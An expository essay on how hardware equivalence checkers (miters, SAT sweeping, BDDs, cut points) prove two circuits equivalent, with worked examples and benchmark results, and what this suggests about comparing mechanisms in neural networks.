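# Why hardware equivalence checking works and what it implies about mechanistic similarity

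## What it means to prove two circuits equivalent

Equivalence checking is the part of hardware verification that proves two descriptions of a digital circuit behave identically. Industry has used it widely for more than twenty years, according to *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024). Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys all sell tools for it. The circuits can have millions of gates, and computer scientists believe the general problem has no efficient algorithm. The tools usually find a proof anyway, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

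### From a written description to gates

A digital circuit works on signals that are either 0 or 1. Its smallest parts are gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when the two differ. An inverter (NOT) flips its single input. Gates wired together without loops form combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on the present inputs. Registers add memory, each storing one bit and updating it on the tick of a shared clock. A circuit with registers is called a sequential circuit, and it can respond to the same input differently at different times.

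Designers usually write a register-transfer description rather than draw the gates themselves. This description, written in a language such as Verilog, specifies which operations happen in which clock cycle, and a logic synthesis tool converts it into a network of gates. Many different formulas express the same Boolean function, and *Logic Synthesis in a Nutshell* (Jiang and Devadas, 2008) attributes the whole art of synthesis to that freedom. The tool searches equivalent networks for one that is smaller or faster. Later programs add test circuitry and swap gates for stronger or weaker ones during physical layout. Engineers also patch the network by hand, often late in the project.

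Each of these steps should preserve the circuit's behaviour, but a software bug or human error can change it. Rerunning the old simulations on the final network catches only the errors that the test inputs trigger. Design teams therefore prove equivalence formally after each step. A mismatch can then be traced to the step that caused it, and the two versions have had less chance to diverge. Jiang and Brayton (2006), in *Retiming and Resynthesis*, also recommend checking after each step because it requires less computation. A passed check does not show that the original description was correct.

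### The miter

Two combinational circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every allowed input. Two sequential circuits must give the same outputs for every input sequence. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) defines a sequential circuit by its inputs, its outputs and one state variable per register. The definition also includes a formula for each output, and an initial value and a next-value formula for each state variable.

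The usual way to pose the question is to build a third circuit, called a miter. In the standard construction, which Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, the miter feeds the same inputs to both designs, XORs each pair of corresponding outputs, and ORs the results together. It outputs 1 exactly when the designs disagree, so they are equivalent if no input can make it output 1.

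The circuit a AND (b OR c) uses two gates, while (a AND b) OR (a AND c) uses three.

| a | b | c | b OR c | first output | a AND b | a AND c | second output | miter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
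| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column contains only 0s, which is a complete proof that the two circuits are equivalent. This method does not scale to large circuits because a table for n inputs has 2ⁿ rows. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs, so its table would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, and a machine checking a billion rows a second would take nearly 600 years.

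### Four ways round the truth table

A SAT solver is a program that takes a Boolean formula and either finds an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes it true or proves that none exists. Solvers read a formula as a list of clauses that must all hold, each clause being an OR of variables or negated variables. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2022) gives the standard translation, which assigns each gate's output its own variable and adds a few clauses that tie it to the gate's inputs. For an AND gate x with inputs p and q, the clauses are (NOT x OR p), (NOT x OR q) and (NOT p OR NOT q OR x). The example miter has six gates and becomes nine variables and twenty clauses, one of which requires the miter to output 1. A satisfying assignment then gives an input on which the circuits differ, as *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) explains, and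 if there is none the circuits are equivalent. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. They guess a value, work out what it forces, and if they reach a contradiction, add a clause that rules out the cause. In the example, guessing a = 0 forces both outputs to 0, which is a contradiction, so the solver adds a clause requiring a to be 1. Guessing b = 1 also fails, so b must be 0. Both values of c then fail, which proves the circuits equivalent.

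Such a run produces a resolution proof. Resolution has a single rule: from (B OR x) and (C OR NOT x), infer (B OR C). A proof of unsatisfiability ends in the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Call the two outputs f and g, and write q for a AND b and r for a AND c. If the miter outputs 1, then (f OR g) holds. Since f requires a, we get (a OR g). Since g requires q or r, we get (a OR q OR r). Since q and r each require a, this reduces to (a), the first clause the solver learned. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, recall that CDCL with ideal guesses and restarts matches the power of resolution up to a polynomial factor. A formula with only long resolution proofs will therefore take such a solver a long time, whatever it guesses.

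A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents the function itself as a graph. Evaluation starts at the top node, which tests one variable, and follows an edge for 0 or for 1 until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If the order of the variables is fixed, identical subgraphs are merged, and every test whose two edges lead to the same place is deleted, the remaining graph is unique for the function. Jiang and Devadas give the proof. Both example circuits produce the same three-node diagram, which tests a, then b, then c. Checking equivalence therefore only requires building two diagrams and comparing them, however differently the circuits work inside. However, a bad variable order can make a diagram much larger, and for integer multiplication Jiang and Devadas report exponential growth under every order.

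An and-inverter graph (AIG) closely follows the circuit's structure. It expresses every gate with two-input ANDs and inversions marked on the wires, so b OR c becomes NOT (NOT b AND NOT c). The conversion is fast, but one function can have many AIGs. AIGs make repeated logic quick to detect. Before creating an AND node, the program looks for an existing node with the same two inputs and reuses it if there is one, a technique called structural hashing. In a miter of two identical circuits, the program therefore adds no new nodes when it reads in the second copy.

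That repetition is hard to see once the circuits are encoded as clauses. Biere and colleagues timed the solver Kissat on a miter of identical circuits, encoded as a formula with 33,368 variables. Kissat took 107 seconds with two recovery techniques switched off and 0.02 seconds with them on. One technique rediscovers duplicated gates, and the other is a form of SAT sweeping, which guesses that internal signals are equal and then proves it. Even when two designs are identical, a method gains little from their similarity if it fails to detect it.

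### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Jiang and Brayton give the worst-case complexity of equivalence checking. Combinational equivalence checking is coNP-complete. A single input on which two circuits differ proves that they are not equivalent, but nobody knows of a short proof that exists for every equivalent pair. (Textbooks often write "NP-complete", which is correct for the opposite question of whether a distinguishing input exists.) General sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A circuit with n registers can have 2ⁿ states, and the first disagreement may appear only after an enormous number of clock ticks. The problem is still PSPACE-complete when one circuit was made from the other by repeatedly moving registers and rewriting logic, if no record of the steps was kept.

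The result for resolution is even firmer because it depends on no unproven assumption. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, cites Haken's 1985 result that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle (n + 1 pigeons do not fit one each into n holes) must be exponentially long. Buss contrasts this with the experience that solvers almost routinely handle instances with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables.

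The two facts are compatible because a completeness theorem concerns the hardest members of an infinite family of circuit pairs. Synthesis tools may never produce those pairs, since nobody designs chips to be hard to verify. But calling real instances "structured" doesn't explain why they are easy. Singh and colleagues review the structural measures proposed so far, including the ratio of clauses to variables, the treewidth of the formula's graph (roughly, how tangled it is) and the graph's clustering into communities. They conclude that no measure both fits real instances and guarantees short proofs.

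Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested those three measures. They took 766 families of hardware model-checking problems, which ask whether a circuit can misbehave within K clock cycles, and timed a solver on each family for every K from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148 (about a fifth), with 17 left unclassified. Problems from industry are therefore not always easy to solve. None of the three older measures separated the linear families from the exponential ones.

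A newer measure, the proofdoor, did better. A proofdoor divides the formula into an ordered series of chunks. After each chunk, a summary called an interpolant records what the chunks so far imply about the variables they share with the rest of the formula. A proofdoor is small when the summaries are short, each chunk is simple, and each clause in a summary depends on few clauses of the one before. Singh and colleagues proved that a small proofdoor guarantees a resolution proof of polynomial length, and that miters comparing x + y with y + x in floating-point arithmetic have small proofdoors. The choice of division matters, because they also found arithmetic miters for which one division forces exponentially large summaries while another yields a short proof. On the linear families, Zhang and colleagues found that the solver usually built up small summaries chunk by chunk, which is informative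 but only a correlation.

### Function, structure and mechanism

Calling two designs "the same" can mean three things. Functional equivalence means that they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Structural similarity means that many internal signals in one design are equal to internal signals in the other, or are simple functions of a few of them. Mechanistic similarity means that two systems reach their outputs through corresponding intermediate computations. In circuits, this is structural similarity, because each wire carries one definite intermediate result. The broader term is necessary for neural networks, where an intermediate result may be spread over many neurons.

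The two circuits in the three-input example compute the same function but have different structures. In the table, b OR c gives 01110111, a AND b gives 00000011 and a AND c gives 00000101. No two of these columns are equal, and none is the inverse of another. The two products do not even determine b OR c, because when a = 0 both are 0 whatever b and c are. Nor do a and b OR c determine a AND b, because the inputs 101 and 110 agree on the first two signals but differ on a AND b. The circuits are still partly alike internally, since b OR c equals the second circuit's output whenever a = 1 and has no effect on the first circuit's output whenever a = 0. Similar structure does not guarantee the same function either, because one wrong gate at the output can make two circuits inequivalent even when every other signal matches.

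Internal similarity between two designs probably shortens the proof that they are equivalent. If the designs agree on k signals partway through, and that agreement is enough to finish the proof, the summary at that point is k equalities of two clauses each. Zhu and colleagues report that high structural correspondence usually makes a miter easy to solve, and that aggressive synthesis destroys this correspondence. When they regrouped the gates of both designs jointly, so that matching regions stayed matched, solving time fell by 62.5 percent. Their method also favours groups of gates that suit a solver, so the reduction can't be attributed to alignment alone.

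Other evidence weakens the suspicion. BDDs often work, and they don't use matching signals. In *Combinational Equivalence Checking using Boolean Satisfiability and Binary Decision Diagrams*, Reda and Salem combined BDDs with Boolean satisfiability to prove a 16-by-16-bit multiplier equivalent to its optimised version. Either technique alone had stalled at the tenth of 32 outputs. The combined proof did not rely on any internal matches, though the two multipliers may well have been alike inside.

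What counts as equivalent is less settled for learned models than for circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) took six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10 and hand-coded them as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 variants they generated reached at least 96 percent accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which algorithm a network runs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the weights and hidden representations of a two-layer linear network can drift continuously while its output stays fixed.

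A single network may not have one mechanism to compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms passed the standard causal test, in which the experimenter alters an intermediate value and checks that network and algorithm respond alike. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, doubt that any similarity measure for ordinary networks can be at once independent of test data, unaffected by reshuffling of weights and practical to compute at scale. Anyone comparing networks has to choose what "the same signal" means, whereas in a circuit the phrase has an exact meaning.

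We do not yet know whether an equivalence proof succeeds because the two designs are alike inside or for some other reason that happens to coincide with likeness, or whether the answer carries over to learned models. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to vary how the two systems are related. An optimiser may have rewritten one circuit to produce the other, someone may have moved the registers, another engineer may have designed the second circuit from scratch, or both circuits may follow the same undisclosed plan. One neural network may be a compressed version of another, may have been trained to imitate it, or may share only its training task. A network can also be compared with an algorithm that a researcher wrote to explain it.

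## A circuit and its optimised copy

Equivalence checkers work best when a synthesis tool has made one design from the other. The tool rewrites a few gates at a time, so many of the original circuit's signals remain in the new one, even where different gates compute them. A checker can search for these signals, prove that they are equal in both designs, and use them as intermediate points, called cut points, in proving that the outputs are equal.

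### Many small proofs instead of one large one

The idea goes back to IBM, where Berman and Trevillyan's *Functional comparison of logic designs for VLSI circuits* (1989) replaced one question about two large circuits with several easier questions about smaller, related circuits. Their method gave each signal a signature to reduce the number of pairs that might be equal, then found internal equivalences and used them to prove the outputs equal. They presented the method as a way to make any existing equivalence checker more powerful. The idea was not entirely new even then, since they cited a 1976 IBM note on finding "equivalence points" automatically.

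A circuit with 64 inputs, such as the adder in the previous section, has 2⁶⁴ input patterns. Suppose cut points divide the comparison into ten blocks that each depend on eight signals. These signals can be inputs of the whole circuit or cut points from earlier blocks. Each block has 2⁸ = 256 patterns, so the ten blocks have 2,560 in total, about seven quadrillion times fewer. Each signal added to a block doubles that block's patterns, while each extra block of the same size adds only 256. Real checkers use BDDs or SAT solvers instead of listing patterns, but they also benefit from considering fewer signals at once.

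Equality is a stricter condition than the proof needs. Brand (1993) combined divide and conquer with a test generator, a program that chip makers use to find inputs that would reveal a manufacturing fault. *Using SAT for Combinational Equivalence Checking*, by Goldberg, Prasad and Brayton, explains the method. To test whether signal y can replace signal x, the checker replaces x with a gate computing x XOR y and asks the test generator for an input that would reveal that gate being stuck at 0. If no such input exists, no difference between x and y ever reaches an output, so the replacement is safe. Optimisers change signals in situations where no output depends on them, so this test can find matches that a test for equality would miss.

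In 1997 Andreas Kuehlmann and Florian Krohm brought BDDs into the method. Their checker built diagrams for internal signals from several cuts at once, working on the smallest diagrams first and abandoning any that grew past a limit. Two signals with the same diagram over the same cut are equal, so the checker could merge them. Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification*, call this BDD sweeping and alternate it with a SAT solver. Each round of sweeping shrinks the circuit, and the solver then tries to settle the output within a resource limit. The limits for both sweeping and solving rise in the next round.

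Jerry Burch and Vigyan Singhal, who combined BDDs with other methods in 1998, explained that cut points exist because deriving one design from the other almost guarantees that internal signals match. Goldberg and colleagues likewise attribute the similarity between the circuits they compare to the way engineers design chips. BDDs were still the usual tool when they wrote, but their checker used only SAT algorithms. It ran more than a hundred times faster than earlier SAT-based checkers. It was typically two or three times slower than a leading commercial tool based on BDDs, though sometimes it was faster.

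### SAT sweeping on a small circuit

SAT sweeping finds cut points by simulation and proves them with a SAT solver. Suppose a circuit with inputs a, b, c and d computes f = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (c AND d). An optimiser factors a out of the first two products, which gives g = (a AND (b OR c)) OR (c AND d). The factored part is the three-input example from the previous section.

The checker first applies structural hashing as it reads in the two circuits. Both contain a gate for c AND d, so the checker creates a single node, v, for the two gates. No other gates match. In industrial designs, structural hashing can also merge many gates within a single circuit, because 30 to 50 percent of the gates in a generated netlist are redundant, as Kuehlmann and colleagues report. Their checker also looks two levels of gates back and converts each small group into a standard form, so it can merge some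 groups that have the same function but different wiring.

The checker then simulates both circuits on a few random inputs. The table uses six, with abcd equal to 1100, 1111, 0101, 0010, 1000 and 0111. (Real checkers simulate 32 or more patterns in a single machine operation.)

| Signal | Definition | Belongs to | Values on six random inputs | Value on the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | a AND b | original | 110000 | 0 |
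| q | a AND c | original | 010000 | 1 |
| t | p OR q | original | 110000 | 1 |
| s | b OR c | optimised copy | 111101 | 1 |
| u | a AND s | optimised copy | 110000 | 1 |
| v | c AND d | both | 010001 | 0 |
| f | t OR v | original | 110001 | 1 |
| g | u OR v | optimised copy | 110001 | 1 |

Two signals that differ on even one input cannot be equal. The eight signals form 28 pairs, but only two groups with matching values remain, {p, t, u} and {f, g}. These are the candidate classes. Checkers usually also put a signal in the same class as its inverse, since inversion adds no nodes to an and-inverter graph.

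The checker now runs the SAT solver on the candidates in order from the inputs to the outputs. The solver first finds an input on which p and u differ: a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0. This counterexample becomes a seventh simulation pattern, on which p is 0 and both t and u are 1, so p drops out of the class. The solver then proves that t and u agree on every input, and the checker merges t into u.

After the merge, f and g are both defined as u OR v, so structural hashing detects the duplicate without another solver call. The miter now compares a signal with itself, so its output is always 0 and the circuits are equivalent. The whole check took two solver calls, one of which produced a counterexample and the other a proof.

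The order matters because, as Amarú, Marranghello and colleagues point out in *SAT-Sweeping Enhanced for Logic Synthesis*, equalities deep in a miter are harder to prove. A solver that began with f and g would have to prove that t equals u along the way. Synthesis tools also use sweeping to remove duplicate logic from a single circuit. Only a few percent of the gates can merge there, and the equalities are easy to prove, so Amarú's team starts from the outputs, because removing a gate near the output can also remove the logic that feeds it.

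Random simulation becomes less informative further from the inputs. For example, the final gate in a wide AND made of two-input gates almost always outputs 0 on random inputs. In three industrial circuits, Amarú and colleagues found that 7 to 18 percent of gates never changed value during random simulation, so these gates all landed in the same class even if they computed different functions. They use a SAT solver to construct inputs that make such gates switch.

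*Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2006) describes another way to reduce wasted solver calls. The checker flips one bit of each counterexample at a time and keeps the new patterns that split more classes. On four test circuits, this removed 45 percent of the solver calls that ended in a counterexample.

A complete sweep produces what Mishchenko and colleagues call a functionally reduced and-inverter graph (FRAIG), in which no two nodes compute the same or opposite functions of the inputs. If two circuits are equivalent, their outputs must therefore end up at the same node. Unlike a BDD, a FRAIG is not unique, because the surviving nodes can come from different decompositions of the same function.

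A checker rarely needs the complete FRAIG, since the output may become easy to settle much earlier. Mishchenko's team therefore had the checker try to settle the output directly, then rewrite the miter with fast logic synthesis, then sweep, repeating these steps with growing budgets. Rewriting can merge (a AND b) AND c with a AND (b AND c) without the solver call that sweeping would need. Synthesis can therefore restore matches when applied to the whole miter, even though it hides them when applied to one design. Zhu and colleagues' joint regrouping of gates, described in the previous section, has a similar effect.

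In tests on sixteen industrial miters whose circuits were equivalent, this loop solved each one in under two minutes. The SAT solver MiniSat, working alone, failed to solve ten of them within its half-hour limit. On five others, MiniSat was faster than the loop, in one case taking 0.7 seconds to the loop's 54. Searching for cut points takes time, and some miters do not need it.

### Mismatches that can never happen

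The earlier estimate of 256 patterns per block treats the eight signals entering a block as free inputs, which can take any combination of values. In the real circuit, some combinations may never occur. Two signals that agree on all 256 patterns therefore agree in the real circuit, but two that disagree may do so only on patterns that never occur, which makes the mismatch a false negative.

For example, let y = a AND b and z = a OR b be two cut points. One design continues with y XOR z and the other with z AND NOT y.

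| a | b | y | z | y XOR z | z AND NOT y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| never occurs | never occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both functions equal a XOR b, so they agree on every input. If the checker treats y and z as free, it also includes the case y = 1, z = 0, where the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0. That case can't occur in the circuit, because y is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and then z is also 1.

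To resolve this, a checker has to bring back some of the logic behind the cut. A BDD-based checker can move the cut backwards and rebuild both diagrams in terms of earlier signals, here a and b. Goldberg and colleagues object that nobody has a good rule for how far back to go, so the new cut is often further away and larger than necessary. A SAT solver can start from the existing cut and add the definitions of y and z to the formula. Setting y = 1 forces a = 1, which forces z = 1 and contradicts z = 0, so the solver reaches the contradiction without guessing any values.

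Their checker builds this into the search for cut points. It takes a small group of signals on the cut and tries every combination of values, following the consequences forwards and backwards. If a combination leads to a contradiction behind the cut, the checker ignores it. Signals that agree on all the remaining combinations are equal. Harder pairs go to a full SAT solver, which searches back to the inputs if necessary. If the solver finds inputs that give the two signals different values, the signals are not equal.

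Equalities the checker has already proved can also help here. Checkers usually merge the two equal signals immediately. Goldberg's team instead suggests keeping both and adding the equality to the formula as a constraint, because an impossible combination will often violate it straight away. The solver can then dismiss the same false negative later without repeating the search.

Another option is to accept missing some matches. The solver Kissat sweeps only a small neighbourhood of each variable at a time, and treats signals at the edge as if they could take any value. Any equality it proves there also holds in the whole formula, as Biere and colleagues explain, but it can't prove some equalities that are true. This is reasonable for most circuits, though in arithmetic circuits even a few missing cut points can make the rest of the proof much harder.

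### When a solver does not look for the similarity

Biere and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much these techniques contribute. They took 341 circuits from a 2012 hardware model-checking competition and 324 from the 2020 edition. To remove the memory, they treated each register's output as an input to the circuit and its next value as an output. This works because both copies keep the same registers. If a tool has moved the registers, they may not match.

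The team built two miters from each circuit, one comparing it with an identical copy and the other with a version optimised by ABC, a free synthesis and verification tool from Berkeley. They gave Kissat each miter as a list of clauses, with no separate description of the circuit, and allowed it 5,000 seconds per miter.

The team then separately switched on and off Kissat's two recovery techniques from the previous section, SAT sweeping and congruence closure. Congruence closure merges two gates if they perform the same operation on equal inputs. It does for clauses roughly what structural hashing does for circuits. For comparison, the team ran ABC's sweeping program, which works directly on the circuit.

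| Method | 2012, identical (of 341) | 2012, optimised (of 341) | 2020, identical (of 324) | 2020, optimised (of 324) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissat, both techniques | 341 | 336 | 324 | 309 |
| Kissat, congruence closure only | 341 | 329 | 324 | 305 |
| Kissat, sweeping only | 339 | 334 | 309 | 307 |
| Kissat, neither | 329 | 330 | 296 | 298 |
| ABC sweeping | 341 | 335 | 324 | 320 |

With both techniques off, Kissat solved 329 identical pairs and 330 optimised pairs from 2012, and 296 identical pairs and 298 optimised pairs from 2020. By this count, identical pairs were no easier than optimised ones, even though two copies of the same circuit are as similar as two circuits can be. With both techniques on, Kissat solved every identical pair. As with the single miter timed in the previous section, similarity helped only when the solver had a way to find it.

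Other solvers show the same pattern. For *Clausal Congruence Closure*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) ran several general-purpose solvers on the 2012 miters. In each solver's best configuration, MiniSat solved 297 identical pairs and 294 optimised pairs, and CaDiCaL solved 323 identical pairs and 320 optimised pairs.

These failures occur even though short proofs exist. Suppose the first copy contains x = r AND s, the second contains x′ = r′ AND s′, and the proof has already shown that r equals r′ and s equals s′. If x′ is 1, then r′ and s′ are 1, so r and s are 1, and therefore x is 1. That takes four resolution steps, and the opposite direction takes another four. A proof that two copies of a circuit with a million AND gates are equivalent therefore takes about eight million steps, which is short by the standards of modern solvers, but the solver has to take the gates in the right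 order to find it.

Nobody knows exactly why solvers miss this proof, but Biere and colleagues give two possible reasons. The first is that an equality consists of two clauses with two variables each, and the solver may have to restart completely between learning one and learning the other. Solvers that restart after every conflict do perform much better on miters. The second is that solvers learn long clauses first, gradually shorten them until they reach an equality, and then start again for the next one. The clauses Kissat learned on identical pairs without congruence closure averaged about 44 literals (variables or their negations), while those in the proofs it produced with congruence closure averaged about two.

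The way a program encodes the circuits can also hide their similarity. One difficult miter in the same paper contains many multiplexers, gates that use one signal to choose between two others. The optimiser had removed unnecessary inverters around them. Kissat solved this miter in 1.8 seconds when it could recognise the multiplexers in the clauses, and in more than 2,000 seconds when that ability was off. It needed about 4,600 seconds for the same two circuits when the encoding broke every multiplexer into AND gates, which left none to recognise.

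The gains are smaller on optimised pairs. Together, the two techniques let Kissat solve six more of the 2012 miters and eleven more of the 2020 miters. Congruence closure alone did not increase the number solved from the 2012 set, because an optimiser leaves fewer exact duplicates of gates. These counts, taken at a 5,000-second limit, don't reflect any time saved on miters that both versions solved. ABC, which works on the circuit itself, solved 320 of the optimised pairs from 2020, compared with 309 for Kissat.

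Kissat's records show that many equalities survive optimisation. It found 446,784 in the optimised miters from 2012, or about 1,300 per miter, although some of these may link two signals within a single design. More than nine in ten of its solver queries during sweeping ended in a counterexample, so many more of the candidate equalities it tested were false than true.

### Sweeping whole words

All of these methods work on single bits, but designers write their circuits in terms of words, such as 32-bit numbers, and operations such as addition. *SMT-Sweep* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies sweeping to words. It replaces the SAT solver with an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to objects such as fixed-width numbers and memory arrays. As before, the program simulates the words, tries to prove candidates equal from the inputs upwards, merges those it proves equal, and feeds counterexamples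 back into the simulation.

Working with words allows some shortcuts. If the user fixes a control input to select one operation, the program keeps that input fixed during simulation and can find equalities that hold only for that operation. It can also compare the contents of two lookup tables directly, and can match one table in the first design with two smaller tables in the second without calling the solver.

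On eleven test problems, Yang and colleagues' program was on average about 44 times faster than ABC's bit-level sweeping and 69 times faster than Bitwuzla, a leading SMT solver, used without sweeping. In one test they compared two circuits for the AES encryption standard, one that computes the result in a single pass and one that reuses the same hardware over several clock cycles. Their program reduced the formula from 6,396 nodes to 3,762 by sweeping and finished in about 4 seconds. ABC took 816 seconds, and Bitwuzla had not finished after an hour.

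The number of merged nodes is a poor guide to the benefit, because a few merges can help a great deal if they cover the difficult part of the circuit. In a comparison of a combined multiply-and-divide unit with a reference multiplier, sweeping removed only 19 of 94 nodes, but merging them was enough to settle the multiplication at the word level. The check took 0.16 seconds, while Bitwuzla broke the words into bits and again ran out of time after an hour. In three processor problems, which contain both a specification and an implementation of an instruction, sweeping removed about 0.2 percent of the nodes and was two to eight times faster than Bitwuzla.

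Other recent work exploits other sources of similarity. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) uses the many copies of the same small unit found in arithmetic circuits. Once the checker has proved x equal to x′, it accepts that y equals y′ without a new proof if the second pair has the same structure as the first. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) adds sweeping to programs that check a circuit's behaviour over a fixed number of clock cycles, and reports that it helps when the problem contains several related copies of the hardware. *ReVEAL* (2025) works out how a multiplier was built so that it can be compared with a verified multiplier of the same kind.

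Clauses can obscure useful structure in other SAT problems too, as they did with the multiplexers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes a coding agent that wrote a new SAT solver for each of 189 families of problems. Many of these solvers recover structure lost in the encoding and apply a different algorithm to it. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting more rooks than the rows can hold. The new solvers matched or beat the best results from four past competition winners on 64 percent of the families.

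### Pairs that are similar by construction

These results have a selection problem. Burch and Singhal explain that cut points exist because a synthesis tool derives one design from the other, and this is also how the pairs that engineers check arise. Biere's team likewise built its benchmarks from pairs in which one circuit was always a copy or an optimised version of the other. A collection with no dissimilar pairs cannot show how checkers would perform on them. Success on such a collection is equally consistent with similarity being necessary for a tractable proof and with it being one helpful feature among several.

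The experiments still support the narrower causal claim that searching for matches helps solve more miters. Biere's team switched sweeping and congruence closure on and off while keeping the circuits the same, so the additional solved miters are due to that search. Comparing identical with optimised pairs gives a second test, because optimisation reduces similarity but preserves function. With both techniques on, Kissat solved 341 identical pairs and 336 optimised pairs in the 2012 set, and 324 and 309 respectively in the 2020 set. The drop is what one would expect if similarity helps, although ABC's optimisation is mild enough to leave most of the similarity in place.

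Without either technique, Kissat doesn't search explicitly for matches, but it still solved 97 percent of the optimised pairs from 2012 and 92 percent of those from 2020. It may have used the similarity indirectly, since a learned clause can be half of an equality. In that case, identical pairs should have been easier for it than optimised ones, and they were not. But the optimiser also removes gates, and a smaller formula may have made up for the lost similarity. The counts alone can't separate the two effects, though they do suggest that many of these miters are easy for reasons that have little to do with cut points.

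Conversely, *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) notes that even very similar circuits may have no cut points of the expected kind, though it calls the cut-point method the most efficient one for structurally similar circuits. Suppose one design computes three intermediate bits m₁, m₂ and m₃, while the other computes m₁ XOR m₂, m₂ XOR m₃, and the XOR of all three. Each set of bits determines the other, so the two designs carry the same information at that stage. Yet in general no bit in one set equals a bit in the other, so a checker that looks only for equal signals finds no cut points there.

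The same paper describes experiments on pairs of such circuits, which contained multipliers and were structurally similar but had no functionally equivalent cut points. The researchers checked these pairs with partial quantifier elimination, a technique that can derive whatever relation holds between the signals at a cut, so the user does not have to specify equality in advance. A method that can use a wider range of relations can exploit more kinds of similarity, but deriving the relation may be as hard as the original proof.

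A fair test of whether similarity is necessary requires equivalent circuits that were not derived from each other. Sweeping helps less with such circuits. Mishchenko's team built a checker that relied on internal matches, and left miters with few or no internal equivalences to future work.

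## Two multipliers built in different ways

Multipliers are the standard example of circuits that compute the same function but share few internal signals. Reda and Salem's example of a pair with no structural similarity is a Wallace multiplier checked against a Booth multiplier. General-purpose checkers perform poorly on such pairs. Researchers have had much more success comparing each circuit with the definition of multiplication instead of with the other circuit.

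### Three ways to add up a product

Long multiplication of 11 by 7 in binary (1011 by 0111) produces one row for each bit of 7. A 1 gives a shifted copy of 11 and a 0 gives a row of zeros, so the rows are 11, 22, 44 and 0. Each bit in a row is the AND of one bit of 11 and one bit of 7. Engineers call these ANDs partial products.

The rest of the circuit adds the rows, mostly with full adders. A full adder takes three bits x, y and z from the same column. It outputs a sum bit s for that column and a carry bit c for the next column to the left, so that x + y + z = s + 2c.

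An array multiplier adds the rows one after another. *Toward Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2019) describes it as a grid of ripple-carry adders, in which a carry moves one column at a time. For 11 × 7, the running total goes 11, 33, 77. The grid is compact and easy to lay out on a chip, but its delay grows in proportion to the number of bits.

A Wallace tree takes the rows three at a time and puts every column through a full adder at once, without waiting for carries to propagate. This turns three rows into two with the same total. Here 11, 22 and 44 become 49 and 28. Those two and the remaining row of zeros become 45 and 32, which a fast adder then adds. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits, but the wiring is much harder to lay out.

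A Booth multiplier changes the rows themselves. Since 7 = 8 − 1, it can compute 11 × 7 as 88 − 11. The common radix-4 version reads the bits of 7 in pairs, along with the bit to the right of each pair, and turns each pair into a digit from −2 to 2. The pair 11 at the end of 0111 becomes −1, and the pair 01 becomes 2, which stands for 2 × 4 = 8. The multiplier then adds two rows, 88 and −11, instead of four.

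| Multiplier | Rows | Intermediate totals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array, one row per bit of 7 | 11, 22, 44, 0 | 11, then 33, then 77 | 77 |
| Array with operands swapped, one row per bit of 11 | 7, 14, 0, 56 | 7, then 21, then 21 | 77 |
| Wallace tree | 11, 22, 44, 0 | 49 and 28, then 45 and 32 | 77 |
| Booth | −11, 88 | −11 | 77 |

A cut point has to be equal in both designs on every input, so even one multiplication rules out many candidates. The array and the Wallace tree share their partial products and a few sums in the lowest columns. The Booth multiplier doesn't share most of those partial products. The circuit in the second line of the table is a gate-for-gate copy of the first, but swapping the operands is enough to change the running totals.

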